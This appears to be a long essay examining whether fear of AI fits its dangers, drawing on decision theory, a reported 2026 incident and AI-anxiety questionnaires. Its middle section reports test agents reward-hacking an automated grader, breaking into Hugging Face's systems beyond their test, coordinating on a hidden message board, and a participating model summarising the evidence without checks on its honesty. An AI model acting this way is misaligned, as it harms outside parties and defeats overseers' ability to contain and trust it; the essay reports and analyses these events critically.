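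Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, added an argument based on a coin toss. Suppose you may bet on either black or yellow, and you toss a coin to decide which. Your chance of winning is half of *b* plus half of (2/3 − *b*), which is 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow. That equals the chance of drawing red, so not knowing the mix doesn't make your chance of winning any lower than if you had bet on red.

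Defenders of ambiguity aversion reply that the choices follow a consistent rule, though a different one from Savage's. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out such a rule, which judges each bet by the least favorable probability that might be correct. Under this rule, A is preferred to B because it has a 1/3 chance of winning and B might have none, and D is preferred to C because it has a 2/3 chance and C might have only 1/3. Ellsberg had reported that some trained theorists stuck to their choices even after they saw the conflict with Savage's principles.

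The worst-case rule makes sense if whoever filled the urn wants you to lose, and people who distrust AI companies may feel they are in roughly that position. Raiffa's coin is also less helpful outside the laboratory. It works because fewer black balls in the urn means more yellow ones, but people who worry about AI can't place a second bet that is sure to win if the first one loses.

The urn example gives only limited support to fear of AI, because preferring a bet with known odds is not the same as being afraid. In a 1995 study, Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found that people who saw only one bet valued it about equally whether its odds were known or unknown, so the aversion to unknown odds seems to depend largely on comparison. Most people who feel uneasy about AI are presumably not comparing it with a similar technology whose odds of harm they know.

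Everyone also knows which colours are in the urn and what each one pays. With AI, the worst outcome may be one that nobody has thought of, like drawing a ball of a colour that isn't on the list. With no limit on the outcomes to consider, the worst-case rule supports both avoiding AI, because it might kill everyone, and not avoiding it, because a plague that AI could have stopped might do the same.

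### Vivid outcomes and the risks of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this last point about precaution in general. He also doubts that people who fear a catastrophe are responding to its odds. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people think about how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is.

He draws on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 if the chance of a shock was 1%, and $10 if it was 99%. To avoid losing $20, people would pay about $1 at the lower chance and $18 at the higher one. They largely ignored the odds when the threat was a shock. Human extinction is worse than a shock and at least as easy to picture, so someone might feel much the same about it whether the chance was one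 in ten or one in a million.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein adds that precautions carry risks themselves. A regulator who holds back a new medicine protects patients from its side effects, but others may die because they could not get it. Sunstein thinks that people who believe caution settles the matter are looking at only one set of dangers. Amodei, who now wants AI development to slow down, has personal experience of the harm done when a treatment comes too late. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease only a few years before there was a cure, and that he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

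Sunstein's remedy is to weigh costs against benefits, multiplying each possible harm by its probability. One objection is that nobody knows the probabilities for AI. Rottenstreich and Hsee told their participants the odds, so those who ignored the odds were neglecting something they knew. A person who fears loss of control equally at 1% and at 20% may not know which figure is closer to the truth, in which case telling her to pay attention to probability does not help.

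Sunstein partly accepts this. In the same book, he proposes a special principle for catastrophes whose odds nobody can estimate, under which governments may guard against the worst case as long as they consider what the precautions cost. The remaining disagreement is over whether AI belongs among these catastrophes and how much caution would cost.

One argument for caution is that moving too fast could do more permanent harm than moving too slowly. A cure that arrives five years late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, though not those who died waiting, whereas humanity can't recover from extinction. But delay may have permanent effects too. Amodei fears that if careful companies don't build AI, authoritarian governments will control it, and they might not give up that control.

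### The break-in at Hugging Face

In October 2025 Clark's examples were a boat in a video game and some odd behaviour in tests. Nine months later there was a victim, Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models and data. It announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026), the attacker got in through a malicious dataset and reached internal data and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the attacker had altered the public models. OpenAI said only later that the agents were its own and had been taking a test of their hacking skills.

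The research organisation METR then investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to the summary of its report in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the test, which included some impossible problems. They looked for answers that would fool the automated grader, and the attack on Hugging Face was part of their research into how to fool it. According to Olson's *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026), about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

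Clark had said that the boat's problem would return in more powerful systems, and on that important point he was right. OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour partly to reward hacking, which means pursuing the score instead of the purpose behind it, as the boat did.

But the break-in is weaker support for the idea that fear fits a danger *nobody can describe*, because people had described this one in advance. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Hugging Face itself said the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Those who forecast it were worried about something specific. The details were more surprising. The agents used a hidden message board, and a METR employee who had not worked on the report wrote that they had developed their own dialect and hierarchy. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Surprises like these suggest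 that lists of possible outcomes are incomplete, though they don't show whether the missing outcomes are worse than the listed ones.

Several critics think dramatic language made the incident seem more mysterious than it was. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had written about agent "civilizations" whose members felt frustration and sacrificed themselves. Olson objects that there is no evidence the agents felt anything. Olson also argues that such stories distract from OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs it had noticed months earlier. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also found Patel's language misleading. But Seth agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and called for much better testing and containment.

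Others go further and treat the break-in as ordinary negligence. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that talk of rogue agents can hinder official investigations by hiding how the systems work. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writes that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which then followed a logical path to an outside server. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, the computer scientist John Thickstun calls the episode mainly a public-relations story. After all, OpenAI had told the models to attempt advanced attacks. If the critics are right, people already know the remedy, which is to build secure test environments and punish companies that don't.

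Negligence explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't fully explain what they did next. A bank that hires a safecracker to test its vault and leaves the back door open is careless, but it will still be surprised if he goes out through that door and robs the jeweller across the street. It would have more reason for alarm if a cashier did the same. Likewise, the agents' behaviour would have been more worrying if they had been asked to sort e-mails rather than told to act like hackers.

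The limits on METR's investigation make it harder to tell how much was new. OpenAI set the terms, confined the inquiry to one week of a two-month episode, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

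This evidence is disturbing for someone who fears that the experts don't know either. But OpenAI could have removed some of the experts' ignorance by giving the researchers more time and access. The rest came from having to trust one AI system's account of another, and it will be harder to remove as the systems improve.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that there might not be another warning before it was too late. She was right to call this a feeling, because nobody has measured how far away a takeover is or knows whether events are moving towards one. A single break-in shows that such things can happen outside fiction, but not how often they will happen or how bad they could get.

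### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei went further in his September essay, arguing for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He conceded that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic harm. But he worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

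This is a named harm with a date, and people will be able to check part of the forecast by September 2027. If a swarm doesn't do this, though, it may be hard to tell whether it could have.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but he does not want them to stop training models. He proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

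Amodei supports slowing down now because the dangers have become visible enough to study, which differs from the claim that ignorance is itself a reason for fear. He thinks the pause some people demanded in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Supporters of the earlier pause could answer that it would have given governments time to prepare laws and train evaluators, which would have been useful in the summer of 2026.

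Sacks replied that the easiest way for companies not to build superintelligence, AI far smarter than any human, was to agree not to build it. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he called it blackmail for them to demand their preferred rules in return. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a few dominant companies were asking permission to form a cartel.

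Dave Karpf, who has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, gives a more careful sceptical answer in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes Amodei means what he says, but objects that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public" and that the plan trusts the industry to police itself. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government places them in banks and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom Anthropic invites in would either depend on the industry for high salaries or earn a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn, and then apply for jobs there.

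Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is strong, though Amodei also wants governments to require other companies to let them in. But the criticism doesn't address the danger itself, since someone can think Amodei's fear fits the danger and still think he is the wrong person to decide what to do about it. The remark about going public is more relevant to the fear, because we expect a frightened person to behave differently from a calm one. Amodei can answer that if Anthropic alone held back, others would build the technology less carefully. That may be true, but a company could use the same argument to excuse almost any pace of development.

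The governments that would have to agree to a slowdown were not persuaded. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Sunstein would recognise the problem, because slowing down carries the risk of falling behind a rival, and nobody knows the odds or consequences of that either.

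## Can dread and worry be measured apart?

A psychologist who wanted to know whether the retired nurse's dread of AI differs from the translator's worry about her job would need a questionnaire that can distinguish the two feelings. Perhaps both women feel the same unease, and the translator is just better at explaining hers. Researchers have written several questionnaires about *AI anxiety*, meaning fear or unease about AI, but mostly for other purposes, such as predicting who will be motivated to learn to use the technology.

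### What the questionnaires ask

The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang published in 2019, exists in German, Turkish, Persian and several other languages. People rate 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and researchers add up the ratings. The statements fall into four parts. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, lists the number of statements in each part, and *Born to Fear the Machine?* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an English example from each.

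| Part | Statements | Example | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious." | Nerves about a task, mostly without a stated harm |
| Job replacement | 6 | "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job." | Named harms |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | "I am afraid that an AI technique/product may lead to robot autonomy." | A mixture |
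| AI configuration | 3 | "I find humanoid AI techniques/products (e.g., humanoid robots) scary." | Unease without a stated harm |

*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) includes all 21 statements in German. Most of the eight statements about learning describe anxiety about reading the instructions for an AI product, taking a course or trying out its functions. Only one, about failing to keep up with progress, mentions a bad outcome. Someone can be nervous about driving lessons without being afraid of cars, and a high score on the learning statements is similarly weak evidence of whether a person fears what AI will do.

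All six statements in the job replacement part are about a specific harm. Besides job loss, they cover the fear that AI will make people dependent, lazier or worse at reasoning, which was the most common kind of answer when Pew let people explain their concerns in their own words.

"Sociotechnical blindness" originally meant forgetting that AI systems depend on people, but the statements under this heading cover fear of misuse, of malfunctions, of robots becoming independent and of "various problems" that AI might cause. Someone who fears that criminals will misuse AI has not forgotten about people, yet their answer raises their score for blindness. The statements also mix fairly definite harms, such as misuse and malfunction, with unspecified "various problems".

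Later researchers have read this heading in different ways. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a review that combines results from many studies, describes this part as beliefs about people's lack of knowledge of AI. *Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and future career concerns*, a study of students in Jordan, lists the four parts as performance, societal impact, job displacement and interaction. Anyone comparing results therefore has to compare the statements rather than the headings.

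The last part of the scale, AI configuration, comes closest to measuring diffuse dread. Its final statement is that humanlike AI frightens the respondent, though he doesn't know why. No other statement in the scale describes unexplained fear. But this one applies only to humanlike machines, and the retired nurse who thinks AI is going somewhere bad may find a humanlike robot silly rather than frightening.

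The Fear of Autonomous Robots and AI scale, which Kerbage and colleagues used with young Arabic speakers, has only four questions. One asks about robots that make their own decisions, which is an ability rather than a harm. Someone who reports fear of such robots may be thinking of a driverless lorry that fails to brake, or of nothing in particular. When the scale's developers gave it to 1,541 Americans, about 26% reported heightened fear, but that figure can't show how many of them had a specific harm in mind.

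Other questionnaires combine feelings with opinions. The one in *When self-control is no longer a protective factor* adds together people's agreement with "I feel very nervous standing in front of a robot or AI" and their agreement that relying too much on AI is bad, though a calm person can easily agree with the second statement.

### What a total score hides

People with the same total score on Wang and Wang's scale can fear different things. Someone who answers 7 to all six statements about job replacement and 1 to everything else scores 57. So does someone who answers 7 to the three statements about humanlike robots and to three of the four about sociotechnical blindness, and 1 to the rest. Both would count as less anxious than average in Germany, where Hajek and colleagues surveyed 3,270 adults in January 2025 and found a mean of 69.6.

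The four parts are therefore more informative than the total. Hajek and colleagues compared two models of the answers, one with a single anxiety behind all 21 statements and another with a separate anxiety for each part. On a common measure of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually hope for about 0.95, the single-anxiety model scored 0.67 and the four-anxiety model scored 0.96.

The four are not independent, though. Scores for job replacement correlated at 0.79 with scores for AI configuration, so Germans who feared for jobs also tended to find humanlike robots frightening. Job replacement is the part closest to named harms and AI configuration is the part closest to diffuse dread, and the two share about 62% of their variation (0.79 squared). Job replacement and sociotechnical blindness correlated even more strongly, at 0.86.

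Some of this agreement may come from the format. All 21 statements are worded in the same direction, so a person who tends to agree with any statement will score high on every part. Adding a few reversed statements, such as "Humanlike robots don't bother me," would help researchers notice these people.

Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, covered more ground. In 2024 they gave 63 questions, adapted from older questionnaires, to 1,151 adults and found nine dimensions:

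- general AI anxiety;
- discomfort when interacting with AI;
- technophobia, or avoidance of new technology;
- technoparanoia, or suspicion of surveillance and misuse;
- fear of a machine revolt;
- job replacement anxiety;
- sociotechnical blindness;
- confidence with technology;
- willingness to learn about AI.

The last two are not anxieties, and willingness to learn had the highest average of the nine, 4.03 out of 5. Some of the anxieties are predictions, such as "AI technologies will lead to widespread job losses", which an economist could agree with without feeling anxious.

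Still, this survey comes closer than Wang and Wang's scale to comparing vague and specific unease. Its general AI anxiety dimension includes the statement "I feel uneasy about the increasing role of AI in daily life", which doesn't mention a particular harm, while its technoparanoia dimension includes one that does, "AI is being secretly used to monitor society". The two dimensions correlated at 0.46, so they shared about a fifth of their variation, which suggests they are related but clearly different.

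But I wouldn't rely on this figure. Uğur and Dursun credit 34 of the survey's questions to Wang and Wang's scale, which has only 21, so it is unclear what some of the dimensions measure. Willingness to learn rises with general AI anxiety in one analysis (a correlation of 0.61) and falls with it in another. Overlap between the predictors in the second analysis could explain the reversal, but Uğur and Dursun report hardly any. The published article also contains a reference to a "Table X (to be inserted)". Respondents came from mailing lists, social media and public institutions, so they don't represent any country's population.

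### Whether AI anxiety is a disorder

Hajek and colleagues point out that nobody has established a score on Wang and Wang's scale that separates ordinary from pathological anxiety. In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review from August 2026, Jo says that AI anxiety is not an established diagnosis. She regards it as a response to stress that can worsen existing vulnerabilities and symptoms.

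In Hajek and colleagues' survey, AI anxiety correlated modestly with symptoms of general anxiety (0.34) and depression (0.32). In earlier research, scores on a questionnaire about fear of war had correlated with general anxiety at 0.64. Hajek's respondents answered only once, so general anxiety may have led to fear of AI, fear of AI may have led to general anxiety, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both.

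Jo sorts AI anxiety into five domains:

- being unable to learn or adapt;
- losing one's job and role;
- distrust of AI systems and loss of control;
- blurring of the line between humans and machines;
- catastrophe in the future.

Jo writes that the last of these may involve "persistent but poorly defined fears of the future", which is close to diffuse dread. A psychiatrist could use the list to ask more precise questions than "Are you anxious about AI?", but she drew it from the literature and has not tested whether patients' fears divide this way.

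Jo's definition of AI anxiety also includes a disputed claim about why people are afraid. She defines it broadly as fear, anxiety and stress that stem from too little understanding of AI's possible effects or too little control over them. This definition excludes an engineer who understands a system well and can switch it off, but still fears what her employer will do with it. Hajek and colleagues instead define AI anxiety as fear due to challenges that AI brings to a person's own life, which excludes someone who fears only for people not yet born.

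Jo wants clinicians to judge whether a fear rests on realistic risks or has become persistent and out of proportion to the actual threat. Clinicians can sometimes do this when the feared harm is specific. If an office worker is sure software will replace her by Christmas, her psychiatrist can ask what her employer has announced. But a psychiatrist can't check a patient's estimate of the risk of extinction, and neither can people who call public fear of AI a panic.

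Jo's other criteria avoid this problem. A clinician can find out whether a patient sleeps badly, has withdrawn from friends, avoids tasks that involve AI or has thought about suicide. A patient may need treatment even if the fear turns out to be justified, just as someone kept awake by a war may need help sleeping.

Jo suggests treatments including cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients examine the thoughts that keep them anxious. In her example, a patient who thinks AI will take his job completely learns to think instead that it may automate some tasks while his judgement remains crucial. This is reasonable if the new thought is true. But retraining would help a translator more if her agency had just cancelled her contract, and Jo says that individual therapy may not be enough when the threat comes from the workplace. She also notes that few studies have tested any treatment for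 AI anxiety.

### One factor behind sixteen concerns

In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The concerns included scams, job losses, weaponised drones, superintelligence and the possibility that AI systems might suffer. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that every concern correlated positively with every other, at 0.48 on average, and that a single factor accounted for about half of the variance. People who feared for jobs, for example, also tended to worry more about romantic relationships with chatbots, which one would not expect if people had separate reasons for each worry.

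Statisticians rescale the answers to each question to have a variance of 1, so 16 questions have 16 units of variance in total. A factor's *eigenvalue* is the number of units it explains. If the answers were unrelated, each factor would have an eigenvalue of about 1 and explain about 6% of the variance. A factor that explains half the variance has an eigenvalue of about 8. The average correlation gives almost the same result. If every pair of questions had a correlation of 0.48, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 15 × 0.48 = 8.2, which is 51% of 16.

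A factor this strong explains about half the variance in the answers, so each question correlates with it at about 0.7 on average (0.7 squared is roughly half). A woman who is unusually concerned about scams is therefore probably also unusually concerned about armed drones. The other half of the variance comes from concerns specific to each topic and from careless or inconsistent answers.

The analysis measures how people differ from one another, so it doesn't show that half of people's concern about AI is dread. If everyone were equally terrified of fake videos, that fear would contribute nothing to any factor, because everyone would give the same answer.

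The factor may be general dread. Some people may be apprehensive about AI as a whole and apply that apprehension to whatever harm an interviewer mentions. That would explain why concern about AI's own suffering rises and falls with the other concerns, since fear of losing a job gives a person no obvious reason to care more about whether software is in pain.

The factor could also reflect how people use rating scales. Some people choose high numbers on any scale and others stay near the middle, which alone would make all 16 answers correlate. Average ratings can't rule this out. AI suffering was rated much lower than anything else, but people who tend to choose high numbers could still have rated it higher than other respondents did.

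A general tendency to be anxious would have a similar effect, and there is some evidence for one. Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their* (2017) reports that people afraid of robots, AI and technology they don't understand were much more likely to have anxiety-related problems. In Germany, though, symptoms of general anxiety shared only about 12% of their variation with AI anxiety, and intolerance of uncertainty explained even less of the fear among Kerbage and colleagues' respondents. General anxiety probably contributes to the factor but is unlikely to account for most of it.

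The belief that AI will become extremely capable might produce much of the pattern without any dread. Someone who holds it has good reason to expect more job losses, closer surveillance, deadlier weapons and greater power for the companies that own AI. This explanation works less well for the concern that AI will fill the internet with low-quality articles and pictures, since better AI should reduce that problem.

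Participants' characteristics don't help much in choosing between these readings. Twelve traits, including age, education, politics, income and religiosity, together explained only 8% of the differences in overall concern. About half of the participants read one sentence about each concern, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The description of superintelligence ended with the possible death of all life on earth. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. They would make little difference if people answered from a general attitude, but also if people already knew about the harms.

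A more basic limitation is that all 16 of the survey's questions name a harm, so none measures dread without one. The results show that worries about named harms are correlated, but not whether dread is correlated with them. To find out, Travis M. would have to add questions that the nurse could answer and test whether those questions belong to the same factor.

The number of factors a study finds also depends on its questions. Wang and Wang ask eight very similar questions about learning to use AI, so the answers form their own group. Clearer Thinking asked about each concern once, which leaves little chance for such groups to appear. One study finds four anxieties, another nine and a third mainly one. These results contradict each other less than they seem to, but they mean that counting factors can't settle how many kinds of fear people have.

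### Being scared of robots and worrying about them

Tan and colleagues came closer to comparing dread and worry directly. They gave 324 Chinese twins aged 25 to 35 Wang and Wang's scale, along with a questionnaire that measures two attitudes toward robots separately. Some of its statements are about personal unease around robots, such as "Robots scare me," and others are about what robots may do to society, such as "Robots may make us even lazier."

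Personal unease about robots and worries about society correlated at only 0.16. Since twins resemble each other, Tan and colleagues repeated the calculation many times with just one randomly chosen twin from each pair, and the correlation fell to 0.03. On a scale from 1 to 7, unease averaged 3.07 and worries about society averaged 5.50. Most of these young adults apparently expected robots to do some harm without finding them scary.

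The two sets of answers were also related in opposite ways to how much people liked robots. People who said they would feel relaxed with a robot at home were less uneasy around robots but worried slightly more about what robots might do to society. A general dread, or a habit of choosing high numbers, should have pushed both sets of answers in the same direction.

This is the best evidence that unease and worry can be measured separately. However, the same people's scores for sociotechnical blindness, which mostly reflect worry about AI being misused or getting out of control, had almost no correlation with their worries about robots in society (0.04). Two questionnaires about such similar worries should correlate much more strongly. Either the participants thought of AI and robots as quite different things, or at least one of the questionnaires doesn't measure what it is named for. Personal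 unease also differs somewhat from diffuse dread, because it includes nervousness about being near a machine, which the nurse may never have felt.

Tan and colleagues estimate that genetic differences account for 27% of the variation in personal fear of AI and 32% of the variation in worry about its effects on society, but the study had too few twins to distinguish the two figures. They describe the personal fear as often instinctive and the societal worries as rational. If that were right, one might expect genes to matter more for the fear, but these estimates don't show that.

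### Whether worry and fear lead to different behaviour

Two feelings that people describe in much the same way may still lead them to act differently. Nicholas Smith and Anthony Leiserowitz studied this for climate change in *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition* (2014). In a national survey of Americans, they found that specific emotions predicted support for climate policies better than cultural values or social background did. Worry, interest and hope in particular were associated with more support. Fear was not among the emotions they singled out.

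This agrees with Sander van der Linden's view that worry moves people to act while fear more often paralyses them. But the survey can't show that worry came first, since people who already support a policy may say they are worried because that fits their position. It is also hard for such surveys to separate emotions that the same people tend to feel. If most worried respondents are also afraid, the analysis may attribute to worry alone an effect that the two have together.

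The finding is about climate change and may not carry over to AI. People worried about the climate have known for decades which policies are supposed to help, such as replacing coal with wind power. People equally worried about AI might want a ban on new models, money to retrain workers, or faster development so that another country doesn't build the technology first. Worry could make all of them more active without making them support the same law.

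A direct equivalent for AI is hard to find. Karakış and Erdil (2026), in *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI*, at least measured opinions about AI and anxiety about it separately, in 869 office workers in Türkiye. They asked why employees who trust their employer are more likely to try to feel the friendliness their job requires instead of just putting on a smile. They expected trusting employees to think better of AI, be less anxious about it as a result, and so have more energy for customers. Favourable opinions of AI partly explained the link between trust and trying to feel friendly, but the full chain through lower anxiety did not work as predicted.

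So an opinion about AI and anxiety about AI may have different effects on how people behave. But the study relied on employees' reports of their own behaviour, and how someone treats customers is very different from voting or protesting. The study also measured anxiety by the total score on a shortened version of Wang and Wang's scale, which mixes dread with worry about named harms.

How people react may depend more on the strength of the feeling than on its kind. Karakış and Erdil mention research in which moderate AI anxiety encouraged employees to try new ways of working, while excessive anxiety made them less optimistic. Jo similarly thinks that some anxiety about keeping up can motivate people to learn new skills, but that too much leads to avoidance and self-blame. If so, an employee with strong worry about her job could react much like one with strong diffuse dread, and a researcher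 would be unable to tell from their behaviour which of them could name a harm.

### Believing in extinction without giving it priority

People can also believe in a terrible outcome and apparently feel little about it. In the poll that Jain presented for The Argument, an American magazine, about 93% of the voters who thought extinction from AI likely did not name AI among their two most important issues. Subtracting the published figures from one another gives the full breakdown:

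| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two issues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not say so | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About two-thirds of the voters who gave AI priority did not say that extinction was likely, so they must have had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres. Voters who believed AI would probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. About 7% of them gave it priority, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. The published figures are rounded, so the real difference could be somewhat larger or close to nothing.

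Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. The poll partly supports this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis to make AI matter more to voters.

There are other explanations. A voter who expects extinction in two hundred years may sensibly care more about her rent this month. Another may think no politician can do anything about AI, and so name issues where his vote might count. Some people probably say "likely" to a pollster without having thought about the question before, and would answer differently a week later.

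The Clearer Thinking survey gives a similar impression, though it didn't limit participants to two issues. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth of 16 concerns, well behind misinformation and scams, even though it was the only one whose longer description mentioned the end of all life. Participants were also more concerned about AI's effects on society, where 55% chose one of the two highest answers, than about its effects on their own lives, where 35% did.

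The Argument's poll shows that belief and salience can differ, but neither is the same as dread. A voter who lies awake over AI may still name the cost of living and health care, because she could pick only two issues and lies awake over those too. The poll had no question about how respondents felt, so some of the 25% may be calm and others frightened.

### Questions that would tell them apart

A survey designed to separate diffuse dread from worry about named harms would have to ask about the feeling before it mentions any harm. It could use questions like these, in this order:

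1. When you think about where AI is heading, how uneasy do you feel, from 0 to 10?
2. What, if anything, are you afraid will happen? (The interviewer follows up to three times with "And what would that lead to?")
3. Suppose you knew for certain that this would not happen. How uneasy would you feel about AI then, from 0 to 10?
4. In the past week, how often did you think about this when you were trying to do something else?
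5. Have you done anything because of it, such as saving money, avoiding AI, learning a new skill or writing to a politician?
6. How uneasy do you feel, from 0 to 10, about house fires, a new pandemic and flying?

The translator would probably give a high number, say she feared losing her job, and give a much lower number once she imagined that her job was safe. The student might do the same with loss of control, although he could describe that harm only in outline. If the nurse still couldn't name a harm after three follow-up questions, the interviewer would have to skip the third question and count her high first number as diffuse dread. If someone's unease stayed at 8 after he imagined the harm gone, the interviewer could ask the second question again to see whether he named a new harm to replace it. Critics suspect that people who name harms only to justify a feeling would do this.

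The questions about frequency and behaviour would distinguish people who worry from those who only hold an opinion. The last question is a check on answering habits, since someone who gives 9 to AI, fires, pandemics and flying may be an anxious person or may tend to give high ratings. Adding a few statements that calm people would agree with could help separate the two. What people fear also depends on what AI does and where, as Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) argue, so it would be worth repeating the first question for particular uses, such as medicine or policing.

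Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a named harm. Some answers, such as "It will take over", are difficult to classify, and two people reading the same answers should classify most of them the same way before anyone publishes a percentage. Researchers could also show half of the respondents a list of harms before the second question. If many more people in that half named a harm, some of the worries that ordinary polls report would be the result of showing people a list.

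The third question relies on people predicting how they would feel in an imaginary situation, which they are not very good at. A real change would make a better test. For example, if a translation agency guaranteed its translators' jobs for ten years, researchers could ask them before the announcement, and again a few months later, how uneasy they felt about AI.

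## Does knowing more about AI make people less afraid?

If people fear AI because they don't understand it, they should become less afraid as they learn about it. This is hard to test because knowing about AI can mean passing a quiz, using a chatbot every day, being aware of what could go wrong, or building AI systems for a living, and a person can have one kind of knowledge without the others. Almost all the evidence compares people who already differ in what they know, so it can show that well-informed people are calmer, but not that learning about AI calmed them.

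### Fear as a misunderstanding

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *AI Anxiety*, trace much of the fear to "misunderstanding and confusion about what AI is and can ever be". One cause is what they call sociotechnical blindness, which means overlooking the people AI depends on. A trading program, for example, is only lines of code until somebody connects it to a stock exchange, and the exchange needs investors and companies whose shares they can buy. Stories in which AI carries on without people leave out everyone who would have to keep it running.

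People also confuse two kinds of autonomy. Engineers may call a program autonomous when they can't predict exactly what it will do, as when AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, made moves that surprised its creators. Other people take the word to mean that the program has free will and interests of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of a chess robot, imagined by the researcher Steve Omohundro, that kills whoever tries to unplug it and robs banks to buy chess books. They ask who gave the robot the means to kill.

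Finally, they complain that people who imagine superintelligent machines skip over the long development needed to reach them. Humans would have to make many decisions along the way, so no particular future is inevitable.

Someone who accepted all this should be less afraid of machines escaping human control by themselves. But Johnson and Verdicchio think she would still be justified in fearing the people who invest in AI, design it and decide when it has been tested enough. If they are right, knowing more about AI will change what people fear, whereas critics who want to educate the public usually hope it will make people less afraid.

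The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of Johnson and Verdicchio's argument, since people had designed the test and failed to contain the agents. But it also shows a weakness in the argument, because clearing up the confusion about autonomy would not have made the agents any safer. Johnson and Verdicchio thought Omohundro had taken a metaphor literally when he wrote that even a harmless-looking goal could lead a machine to break into computers. OpenAI's agents had been told to hack, but they didn't need free will to break into another company's computers.

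### People who score well on AI literacy

Most people assume that those who understand AI are keener to use it. Before their main research, Tully, Longoni and Appel asked four groups about this, including business students and LinkedIn users, and between 64% and 74% of each group expected it to be true (*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, 2025). All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers with more AI literacy, meaning factual knowledge of AI.

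The seven studies that followed mostly found the opposite. In a comparison of 27 countries, people were more receptive to AI where AI literacy was lower. Students who scored lower on a 25-question test were more willing to use AI for their assignments. Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can predict whether a joke is funny may think it has a sense of humour and feel awe, while someone who knows that it matches patterns is less impressed. When the researchers described tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people with higher literacy were more receptive.

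Tully and colleagues found that people with higher AI literacy were less afraid of AI and thought it more capable and more ethical, yet were less inclined to use it. Someone who knows how a magic trick works may likewise be neither frightened by it nor interested in seeing it. Willingness to use AI is therefore a poor measure of how people feel about it. The results on fear itself agree with the prediction that people who know more about AI are less afraid of it.

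*The influence of college students' AI literacy on perceived usefulness* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 563 Chinese undergraduates. Students with higher AI literacy tended to have less AI anxiety. The correlation was about −0.5, which means the two shared about a quarter of their variation, much more than fear of AI shared with intolerance of uncertainty among Kerbage and colleagues' respondents.

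However, the students rated their own literacy, and a confident student may report high knowledge and low anxiety regardless of how much he knows. Li and colleagues measured anxiety with Wang and Wang's scale, which includes statements about learning to use AI. Students who say they can use AI well will naturally score low on those statements.

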